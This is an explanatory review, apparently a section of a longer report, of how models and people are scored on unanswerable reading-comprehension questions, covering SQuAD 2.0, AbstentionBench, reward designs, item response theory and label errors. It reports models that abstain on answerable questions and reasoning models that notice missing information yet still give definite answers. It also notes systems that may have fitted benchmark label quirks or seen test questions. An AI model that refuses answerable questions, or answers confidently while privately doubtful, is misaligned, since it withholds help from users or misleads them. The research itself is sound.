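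Published training data still mattered, because SQuAD 2.0 came with 43,498 unanswerable training questions that crowdworkers had written under the same instructions as the test questions. A team could train any new pretrained model on them to make it good at that kind of question. The skill was narrow, since a BERT model trained this way abstained on only 28% of some much simpler unanswerable questions. A new type of question can therefore stop separating models from people long before models can handle such questions in general.

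### AbstentionBench

People mostly use today's language models without training them on a particular dataset, so the SQuAD 2.0 leaderboard is a poor guide to how those models behave. Kirichenko and colleagues built AbstentionBench to test models without that training. They reviewed 82 datasets, used 17 of them, and made three more from existing mathematics and science tests. The benchmark has over 35,000 unanswerable questions.

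The benchmark sorts its questions by the reason a model should abstain, such as a false premise or out-of-date information. The category closest to reading comprehension is "underspecified context", in which the supplied text lacks a detail that the question needs. The benchmark includes SQuAD 2.0, MuSiQue and QASPER, a set of questions about research papers.

The share of unanswerable questions varies by dataset. In the three new ones it is half, because the team made an unanswerable copy of each answerable question by deleting everything before the final sentence or clause. Their main measure is recall (*N*), which doesn't depend on that share. A model that always abstains would get 100% recall, so they also measured precision, the percentage of abstentions that are correct, and found it generally high.

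Another language model labeled each response as an abstention or not. Its labels matched those of human annotators on 88% of a sample, so small differences between models may be due to scoring errors.

GPT-4o and Qwen 2.5 32B had the highest average recall. All the models date from early 2025 or before, so the scores don't describe the strongest models of late 2026. The benchmark's findings about training may stay relevant longer. Kirichenko and colleagues used Tülu 3, whose developers released a copy after each stage of training. In most categories, recall tended to rise in the first two stages, when the model learned from example responses and then from preferences between responses. It fell in the last stage, which rewarded correct answers to mathematics problems and similar tasks. On underspecified contexts, recall had already dropped sharply in the first stage. Kirichenko and colleagues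 suspected that the example responses covered too few questions with missing context. If so, the problem resembles CJRC's, where only 3% of the training questions were unanswerable.

Kirichenko and colleagues compared models only with one another, so their results don't measure the gap between models and people. A model with 60% recall on one of their datasets fails to abstain on 40% of the unanswerable questions, but people might miss some of those questions too.

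### What reasoning training does

Reasoning models write out a long chain of steps before they answer. Kirichenko and colleagues compared two of them with the ordinary models they were built from: DeepSeek R1 Distill with Llama 3.3 70B, and s1.1 with Qwen 2.5 32B. Recall was 24% lower on average after reasoning training. It fell even on mathematics and science questions, where such training is meant to improve performance.

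Raising s1.1's reasoning limit from 512 to 4,096 tokens (word pieces) improved its accuracy on answerable questions, but its recall stayed the same on one set of mathematics problems and fell on another. The models often expressed doubt while reasoning, or invented the missing detail, and still gave a definite answer.

The usual training reward explains much of this. Suppose a correct answer earns 1, a wrong answer earns 0, and an abstention earns *c*, a value from 0 to 1. A model that maximises its average reward should abstain when its chance of being right is below *c*. Ordinary reasoning training gives no reward for abstaining, so *c* is 0 and guessing never scores worse than abstaining on average.

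Arora, Liu and colleagues changed the reward in *Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully* (2026). Setting *c* above 0 was unreliable alone. With *c* at 0.4, one small model learned to abstain on every training problem, matching the always-abstain baseline. They avoided this by rewarding both the model's chance of being right and its chance of not being wrong on a logarithmic scale. They also added a sentence to each problem stating how cautious the model should be.

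On a set of competition mathematics problems, asking for the most caution cut the error rate from 79.1% to 8.9% and lowered the share of correct answers by only 3.1 points. Most of the errors became abstentions. Whether a model guesses seems to depend more on the reward than on reasoning.

The caution carried over to AbstentionBench, though the evidence there is weaker. The F1 for abstaining, which combines precision and recall, rose from 0.472 at a low level of caution to 0.677 at the highest. An ordinary model of similar size scored 0.590. But if half the questions in a test are unanswerable, a system that always abstains has an F1 of 0.667. A high F1 alone therefore does not show that a model can tell answerable questions from unanswerable ones. Arora and colleagues did not compare the models with people.

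### SQuAD 2.0 and MuSiQue in 2026

Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, tested ten open models with 3 to 14 billion parameters on 1,000 questions each from SQuAD 2.0 and MuSiQue. The published accuracies imply that half of the questions in each set were unanswerable. They looked at the scores each model gave to possible first words of its response, rather than reading the whole response. A model counted as abstaining if the highest-scoring word was one of 17 words such as "Unfortunately" and "Insufficient". This measure agreed with the full response 97.6% of the time.

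The table gives the percentage of unanswerable questions on which each model abstained (correct), the percentage of answerable questions on which it abstained (false), and the percentage of all questions on which it made the right choice.

| Model | SQuAD 2.0: correct | False | Right choice | MuSiQue: correct | False | Right choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5 4B | 57 | 28 | 64 | 85 | 27 | 79 |
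| Qwen 3.5 9B | 90 | 33 | 78 | 97 | 54 | 72 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 40 | 17 | 62 | 90 | 45 | 72 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 60 | 12 | 74 | 89 | 28 | 81 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 49 | 32 | 58 | 93 | 54 | 69 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 74 | 34 | 70 | 98 | 74 | 62 |
| Ministral 3 3B | 72 | 13 | 79 | 94 | 53 | 71 |
| Ministral 3 14B | 48 | 5 | 72 | 79 | 14 | 83 |
| Phi-4-mini | 45 | 11 | 67 | 78 | 26 | 76 |
| Phi-4 14B | 78 | 35 | 71 | 94 | 45 | 75 |

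On SQuAD 2.0, the last of these percentages is also an upper limit on F1, because every wrong choice scores 0. The best model, Ministral 3 3B, could therefore have scored at most 79 F1, and less if any of its answers were imperfect. BERT scored 83.1 in 2018 after training on the dataset.

Nguyen and colleagues did not test people, but SQuAD 2.0 has a 2018 human score of 89.0 F1 on the development set. If that score applies to their sample, the gap is at least ten points for the best of these models and 31 for the worst, give or take a few points for the first-word method. Small models without special training therefore still show a gap. The ten models don't include the largest current ones, which may do better.

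A better threshold for abstaining would remove some of this gap. Ministral 3 14B abstained on fewer than half of the unanswerable SQuAD 2.0 questions, but its first-word scores ranked a random answerable question above a random unanswerable one 86% of the time, so the scores often contained the information needed to abstain.

When Nguyen and colleagues trained a small classifier on the internal activity behind a model's choice to answer or abstain, the average share of correct choices rose from 69.2% to 81.4%, and false abstentions fell from 32% to 12.7%. These averages also cover KUQ, a set of questions that nobody can answer. The researchers found that the parts of a network that favour answering tend to act in earlier layers, while those that favour abstaining act late and are often too weak to reverse the decision.

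The models abstained more often on MuSiQue than on SQuAD 2.0, although the share of unanswerable questions was the same. On average, they abstained on 90% of MuSiQue's unanswerable questions, compared with 61% on SQuAD 2.0, but also on 42% of its answerable ones, compared with 22%. They may have misclassified difficult questions, which require information from several paragraphs, as unanswerable.

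There is no proper human score for comparison here. The closest figure is one MuSiQue researcher's 90% agreement with the answerability labels. That is seven points above the best of the ten models, but it is based on too few questions to establish a gap of that size.

Some training on SQuAD 2.0 doesn't guarantee a high score. *Contrastive On-Policy Distillation via Dual-Branch Supervision* (2026) used a strong and a weak teacher model to train one Qwen3 model and one Llama model. It kept only training questions that the strong teacher got right at least once in eight attempts and the weak teacher never did. That left 8,080 questions for Qwen3 (27% unanswerable) and 16,359 for Llama (50% unanswerable).

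On the full development set, the Qwen3 model correctly abstained on 71.6% of the unanswerable questions and the Llama model on 73.0%, both better than their strong teacher. Although the two training shares were very different, the similar results don't show that the share was unimportant, because the models and the number of questions also differed. Chan and colleagues' much smaller RoBERTa model, trained on all of SQuAD 2.0, abstained on 81.8% of the same unanswerable questions.

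### Matched pairs and over-abstention

A model can raise its recall on unanswerable questions by abstaining too often. Matched pairs guard against this by including an answerable version of each unanswerable question. If the two versions differ only in the missing information, a model can't succeed by recognising a style of question.

Unmatched questions often differ in style. *Two Axes of LLM Abstention* (Wagner, 2026) used the SelfAware dataset, which mixes factual questions with ones that have no definite answer. A simple classifier given only which words each question contained ranked an answerable question above an unanswerable one 87% of the time.

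In *Load-Bearing Context*, Majmudar and Filatova (2026) made matched versions of 53 puzzles from the United Kingdom Linguistics Olympiad. Each puzzle gives sentences in an unfamiliar language with English translations, and the solver works out the rules and translates new sentences. They removed one example from each puzzle, either a random one or the one whose loss would affect the most questions.

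In a puzzle about Pali, only one sentence contains the word *hoti* ("is"). Removing that sentence leaves too little information to answer two of the questions. By this test, 46 of the 53 puzzles had at least one essential example.

Three leading language models rarely abstained on the altered puzzles, despite instructions to do so when information was missing. But they often gave the correct answer. They may have remembered the published puzzle or worked out the missing word from related forms, which the method doesn't count as available information. SQuAD 2.0's rule would give no credit for such an answer, but giving one is a different failure from inventing an answer. Majmudar and Filatova report no human results on the altered puzzles.

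The false-abstention rate covers only answerable questions, so it doesn't depend on the share of questions that are unanswerable. Precision, the share of abstentions that are correct, does. Llama 3.1 8B abstained on 98% of the unanswerable MuSiQue questions and 74% of the answerable ones, so its precision was 57%. With the same behaviour, its precision would be 92% if nine tenths of the questions were unanswerable and 13% if one tenth were. Scoring by matched pairs also reveals the over-abstention, because the model answered only 26% of the answerable questions and so can't have been right on both questions in more than 26% of pairs.

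Over-abstention also complicates the simplest remedy, telling the model to be careful. Kirichenko and colleagues found that a prompt describing when to abstain raised recall without much loss of precision. Wagner got a worse result from a similar approach with questions from Reddit, about a quarter of which rest on a false premise. Models told to check the premise objected to sound and false premises alike, with a false-challenge rate of 57%. Using a classifier of the model's internal activity to select which questions got the instruction tripled the precision of the objections. Wagner's questions came without passages, and the study compared only models.

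### A comparison that included people

In *Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models*, Tsvilodub, Höth and colleagues (2026) did test people. They recruited 126 participants and analysed the responses of the 83 who passed an attention check. Each participant saw six questions from a pool of 24, half of them unanswerable. Some were school mathematics problems and the rest were common-sense questions from AbstentionBench. In the unanswerable mathematics problems, the benchmark's builders had removed one necessary quantity.

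People recognised unanswerable questions more often than chance, though they were better at recognising answerable ones. All seven reasoning models abstained less reliably than people. The ordinary versions of these models were better at abstaining than at answering, which again suggests that reasoning training is the cause. People took about as long on unanswerable questions as on answerable ones, while the models tended to write more on unanswerable ones. The models typically identified the missing information within the first quarter of their reasoning but continued reasoning anyway.

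The researchers then trained four models with a reward that penalised reasoning beyond that point. The models abstained more reliably and their reasoning became 44% shorter on average, but their accuracy on answerable questions fell by about three percentage points.

This is evidence of a difference between people and reasoning models, but it doesn't measure the gap on a reading-comprehension benchmark. The participants chose between "Answerable" and "Not definitively answerable" after seeing examples of both, while the models wrote free responses to a prompt that mentioned possible missing information. The models were also tested on 500 questions from each of two benchmarks, not just the 24 that people saw.

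## How well is the human side of the gap measured?

The human score depends heavily on how researchers collect and combine people's answers. The procedure for SQuAD 2.0 favoured people more than the one for SQuAD 1.1, which explains part of the wider gap, but the gap would still have grown by nine points if the human score on SQuAD 1.1 had been perfect. Wrong labels narrow the measured gap, because a careful reader loses points on them that a model can earn by learning how the question writers worked.

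### Two procedures for SQuAD

For SQuAD 2.0, Rajpurkar and colleagues hired new crowdworkers to answer every development and test question. Each worker saw a whole article and, for each paragraph, all of its questions in shuffled order. For each question, the worker either highlighted an answer or marked it as unanswerable. The researchers told workers to expect both answerable and unanswerable questions in every paragraph and to spend about a minute on each question. They collected an average of 4.8 answers per question and took a majority vote, breaking ties in favour of answering and preferring shorter answers to longer ones.

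On SQuAD 1.1, a single crowdworker's answer stood for people in general. The two procedures also differed in other ways:

| | SQuAD 1.1 | SQuAD 2.0 | Effect on the growth of the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers behind each human response | 1 | 4.8 on average | Increases it |
| Suggested time per question | 24 seconds | 60 seconds | Increases it |
| Pay per question at that pace | 6 cents | 17.5 cents | Probably increases it |
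| Reference answers to match | At least two for people, three for models | Presumably the same for both | Increases it |
| Ties | None | Count as an answer | Unclear |

The tie rule helps people on answerable questions and hurts them on unanswerable ones. The difference in reference answers arose because the human response on SQuAD 1.1 was itself one of the three references, so people had one fewer to match. (Duan and colleagues corrected for this on CJRC.)

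The majority vote probably mattered most. If five readers each judge 80% of the unanswerable questions correctly and their mistakes are unrelated, the majority is right on about 94% of them. But real mistakes are related. Nearly half of people's wrong answers on unanswerable questions exactly matched the plausible answer, and when most readers choose the same wrong span, the majority answer is wrong too.

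Telling workers to expect both answerable and unanswerable questions gave them a little of what a model learns from its training data. Seeing the questions in one list may have helped them more. Many unanswerable questions were altered versions of answerable ones, so a worker who saw both could notice the change, whereas the models judged each question separately.

One way to estimate how much of the 17.8-point growth in the gap came from the human scoring procedure is to assume that humans scored 100, the maximum, on SQuAD 1.1. The best model scored 85.8, so the gap there was at most 14.2 points. The gap on SQuAD 2.0 was 23.2 points, nine points wider.

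The other correction is to replace the vote on SQuAD 2.0 with a single reader. If the vote was right on 87.7% of the unanswerable questions, as estimated earlier, each of the five readers could have been right on only about 73%, provided their mistakes were unrelated. A single reader would then score about seven points lower overall, and the gap would grow by about 11 points instead of 17.8. This correction would be smaller if the readers shared mistakes and larger if the vote also helped on answerable questions.

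Corrections of this size are realistic. Trischler and colleagues measured a human F1 of 80.7 on SQuAD with their own method, whereas Rajpurkar and colleagues had reported 90.5 on the development set. This 9.8-point difference is almost twice the 5.4-point gap between models and humans on SQuAD 1.1.

### Label errors as a ceiling

A perfect reader scores 0 on any question wrongly labelled unanswerable. If a share *u* of all questions are labelled unanswerable and a fraction *e* of those labels are wrong, the reader loses 100*ue* points, so the loss grows in proportion to *u*. The next table gives the loss for three published estimates of *e*.

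| Unanswerable questions that have an answer | Points lost at *u* = 10% | At 49% | At 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7% (Rajpurkar and colleagues) | 0.7 | 3.4 | 5.6 |
| 10.9% (Yatskar) | 1.1 | 5.3 | 8.7 |
| 17% (Gautam and colleagues) | 1.7 | 8.3 | 13.6 |

By the lowest of these estimates, the highest score an honest reader could get on SQuAD 2.0 is 96.6. People scored 89.5, so mislabelled questions could account for up to a third of the points they lost.

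Answerable questions have faulty labels too. In a sample of 192 from the original SQuAD, Rajpurkar and colleagues called 6.1% ambiguous, because they disagreed with the crowdworker's answer or the question had more than one answer. A reader who chooses a somewhat different span usually gets partial credit and has several reference answers to match, but loses the whole point on a mislabelled unanswerable question. A builder who raises *u* therefore shifts weight from errors that lose part of a point to errors that lose all of it.

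Some unanswerable questions are faulty in a way that the 7% doesn't cover. Vendrow, Vendrow and colleagues (2025), in *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?*, rechecked samples from fifteen benchmarks, including 250 questions from each of three reading-comprehension datasets. They inspected every question that at least one of several leading language models got wrong, and found problems in up to 30% of the reading-comprehension questions. Most of the faulty questions were so open-ended that nobody could list every acceptable answer.

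In SQuAD 2.0, they also found unanswerable questions that were highly ambiguous or made no sense, such as "What isn't the gender income inequality in Bahrain?", which a crowdworker had made by changing "is" to "isn't". The "unanswerable" label is defensible, since the passage can hardly answer this question. But a person might assume a typo and answer what the writer seems to have meant, while a model trained on thousands of similar edits can learn to abstain when it sees "isn't".

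### What item response theory shows

Item response theory, a statistical method from educational testing, can help to find faulty questions. It uses a record of which test-takers got which questions right to estimate the skill of each test-taker and the properties of each question. Rodriguez, Barrow and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluation Examples Are Not Equally Informative*, applied it to 161 systems' responses to the SQuAD 2.0 development set. In their main model, the probability of a correct response is

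*λ* / (1 + e^(−*γ*(*θ* − *β*))).

Here *θ* is the system's skill and *β* is the question's difficulty. Discriminability, *γ*, is how sharply the question separates strong systems from weak ones, and feasibility, *λ*, is the highest probability of answering correctly that any system can reach. If *β* = 0, *γ* = 1 and *λ* = 1, a system with a skill of 2 has an 88% chance of answering correctly, and one with a skill of −1 has a 27% chance. If *γ* is −1 instead, the chances are 12% and 73%. When weaker systems do better on a question, its reference answer may well be wrong.

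Rodriguez and colleagues inspected 60 questions, ten from each of six groups. Questions with negative discriminability, and questions on which the model mispredicted systems' responses, were much more often flawed or wrong than those in the other groups. The small groups limit this evidence, as does the inspectors' modest agreement about what counted as flawed (0.344, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement).

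The question with the lowest discriminability was "Why did the demand for rentals decrease?" Its reference answer is "demand for higher quality housing", which 47% of the systems gave. But the passage describes a fall in the number of quality rental units, not in demand for them, so a system that correctly abstained would score 0. Another question was labeled "unanswerable" although the passage answered it.

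About one question in 20 had a feasibility below 0.434, so even an extremely strong system would match the reference answer less than half the time. Some of these reference answers are correct. For example, one question asks for two types of Turing machine, and the passage names six, but only one particular pair counts as a match. No system gave exactly that pair.

Vania, Htut and colleagues (2021), in *Comparing Test Sets with Item Response Theory*, compared 29 datasets using 18 language models, each at five stages of training. SQuAD 2.0 and NewsQA were among the five datasets with the most difficult examples. But only models took the tests, so the study measured difficulty for models, which is weak evidence about their gap with people. On NewsQA, for example, the human exact-match score was 46.5 and the model RoBERTa's was 57.8. Across the 22 datasets with a human score, the room a dataset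 left for telling strong models apart correlated only weakly (0.21) with people's lead over RoBERTa.

Neither analysis shows whether unanswerable questions are harder or more often faulty than answerable ones. Vania and colleagues looked at the 20 easiest and 20 hardest questions in SQuAD 2.0 and found no clear sign that answerability mattered, but samples of that size would reveal only a large difference. Rodriguez and colleagues fitted a more complex version of their model, with ten dimensions of difficulty. Answerable and unanswerable questions formed visibly different patterns when plotted, but the researchers had little success interpreting the dimensions. They did not publish error rates for each kind of question.

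### Learning the annotators' habits

A model can outscore a perfect reader if it learns to reproduce the labels, including the wrong ones. Suppose 7% of the questions labelled unanswerable do have an answer. A perfect reader abstains on the other 93%, so *N* is 93. Now suppose a model abstains on only 95% of the truly unanswerable questions, but also abstains on 80% of the mislabelled ones because it recognises the question writers' style. Its *N* is 0.93 × 95 + 0.07 × 80, or about 94.

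The style is partly recognisable, since Asai and Choi's model predicted answerability from SQuAD 2.0's questions alone with 63% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing. It is harder to tell whether the leading systems gained from recognising it. IE-Net, the record holder, probably abstained on at least 91% of the questions labelled "unanswerable". If 7% of those questions have answers, it could have done so without matching any wrong labels, but if 17% do, it must have matched wrong labels on at least 8% of all the questions labelled "unanswerable".

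A model can also learn from 87,000 training answers where annotators tend to start and end an answer. On the original SQuAD development set, people scored 93.9 F1 when the answer was a date but 82.4 when it was a verb phrase, which has less obvious boundaries. The best systems on SQuAD 1.1 eventually led people by 8.3 points in exact match but only 4.5 in F1, so much of their advantage came from choosing exactly the words that annotators chose.

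Systems that do unusually well on faulty questions provide more direct evidence. Rodriguez and colleagues found that SQuAD 2.0 questions with low discriminability, which are prone to annotation errors, were hard for every system they compared except ARSG-BERT. They classed that system as overfit, meaning too closely adapted to one set of questions.

In *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, Land and Bikel (2026) examined 114 models on seven benchmarks of multiple-choice questions and of paired responses, where a model must pick the better one. For each question, they tested whether more skilled models were more or less likely to match the label. A language model that weighed the judgements of several others classified 95% of the 200 most suspicious questions as mislabelled. One reward model, a type of model trained to rate responses, matched 78% of the wrong labels they detected,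 compared with 38% for similar models. It may have seen the test questions in training, or its developers may have tuned it too closely to public benchmarks.

### Claims of superhuman reading

In *What's the Meaning of Superhuman Performance in Today's NLU?*, Declerck, Tedeschi and colleagues (2023) reviewed how researchers had obtained the human scores that systems were said to have beaten. They found no real evidence of superhuman performance, but also none that people were still better. They criticised SQuAD 1.1 for basing its human score on one arbitrary annotator, and suggested that low pay may have reduced human scores on SQuAD.

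Crowdworkers answered all of SQuAD's development and test questions, so it avoids critics' most serious complaint, that human scores are based on only a sample of the test questions. This was true of seven of the ten tasks in SuperGLUE, a collection of language-understanding tests. For one task, people answered only 100 of the 3,245 questions. The human scores for UIT-ViQuAD 2.0 and MuSiQue come from similarly small samples.

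Declerck and colleagues cite a study of GLUE, SuperGLUE's predecessor, in which Nangia and Bowman removed doubtful examples by keeping only those on which all five annotators agreed. People's lead over systems grew by more than three points on average. On some tasks, the systems scored lower on these clear examples than on the full set, which suggests that they had learned quirks of the labels. The same effect on SQuAD 2.0 would mean that systems passed people later than March 2019, or by less than the leaderboard shows. The first system to pass them led by the equivalent of two questions, while an error rate of 7% implies about 300 mislabelled questions in the test set.

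The overall score also doesn't show where people lost points. In *What Question Answering can Learn from Trivia Nerds*, Boyd-Graber and Börschinger (2019) object that SQuAD 2.0's single F1 score can't distinguish answering precisely from abstaining correctly. The human score has the same problem, because Rajpurkar and colleagues did not report people's separate scores on answerable and unanswerable questions (*A* and *N*).

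Declerck and colleagues recommend publishing every annotator's individual responses. For SQuAD 2.0, these would be enough to calculate a single-reader score, people's *A* and *N*, and the gap on questions where all readers agreed. Human baseline scores for newer models have similar weaknesses. Wei and colleagues (2025) reviewed 113 of them in *Model Evaluations Need Rigorous and Transparent Human Baselines* and found shortcomings in the methods.
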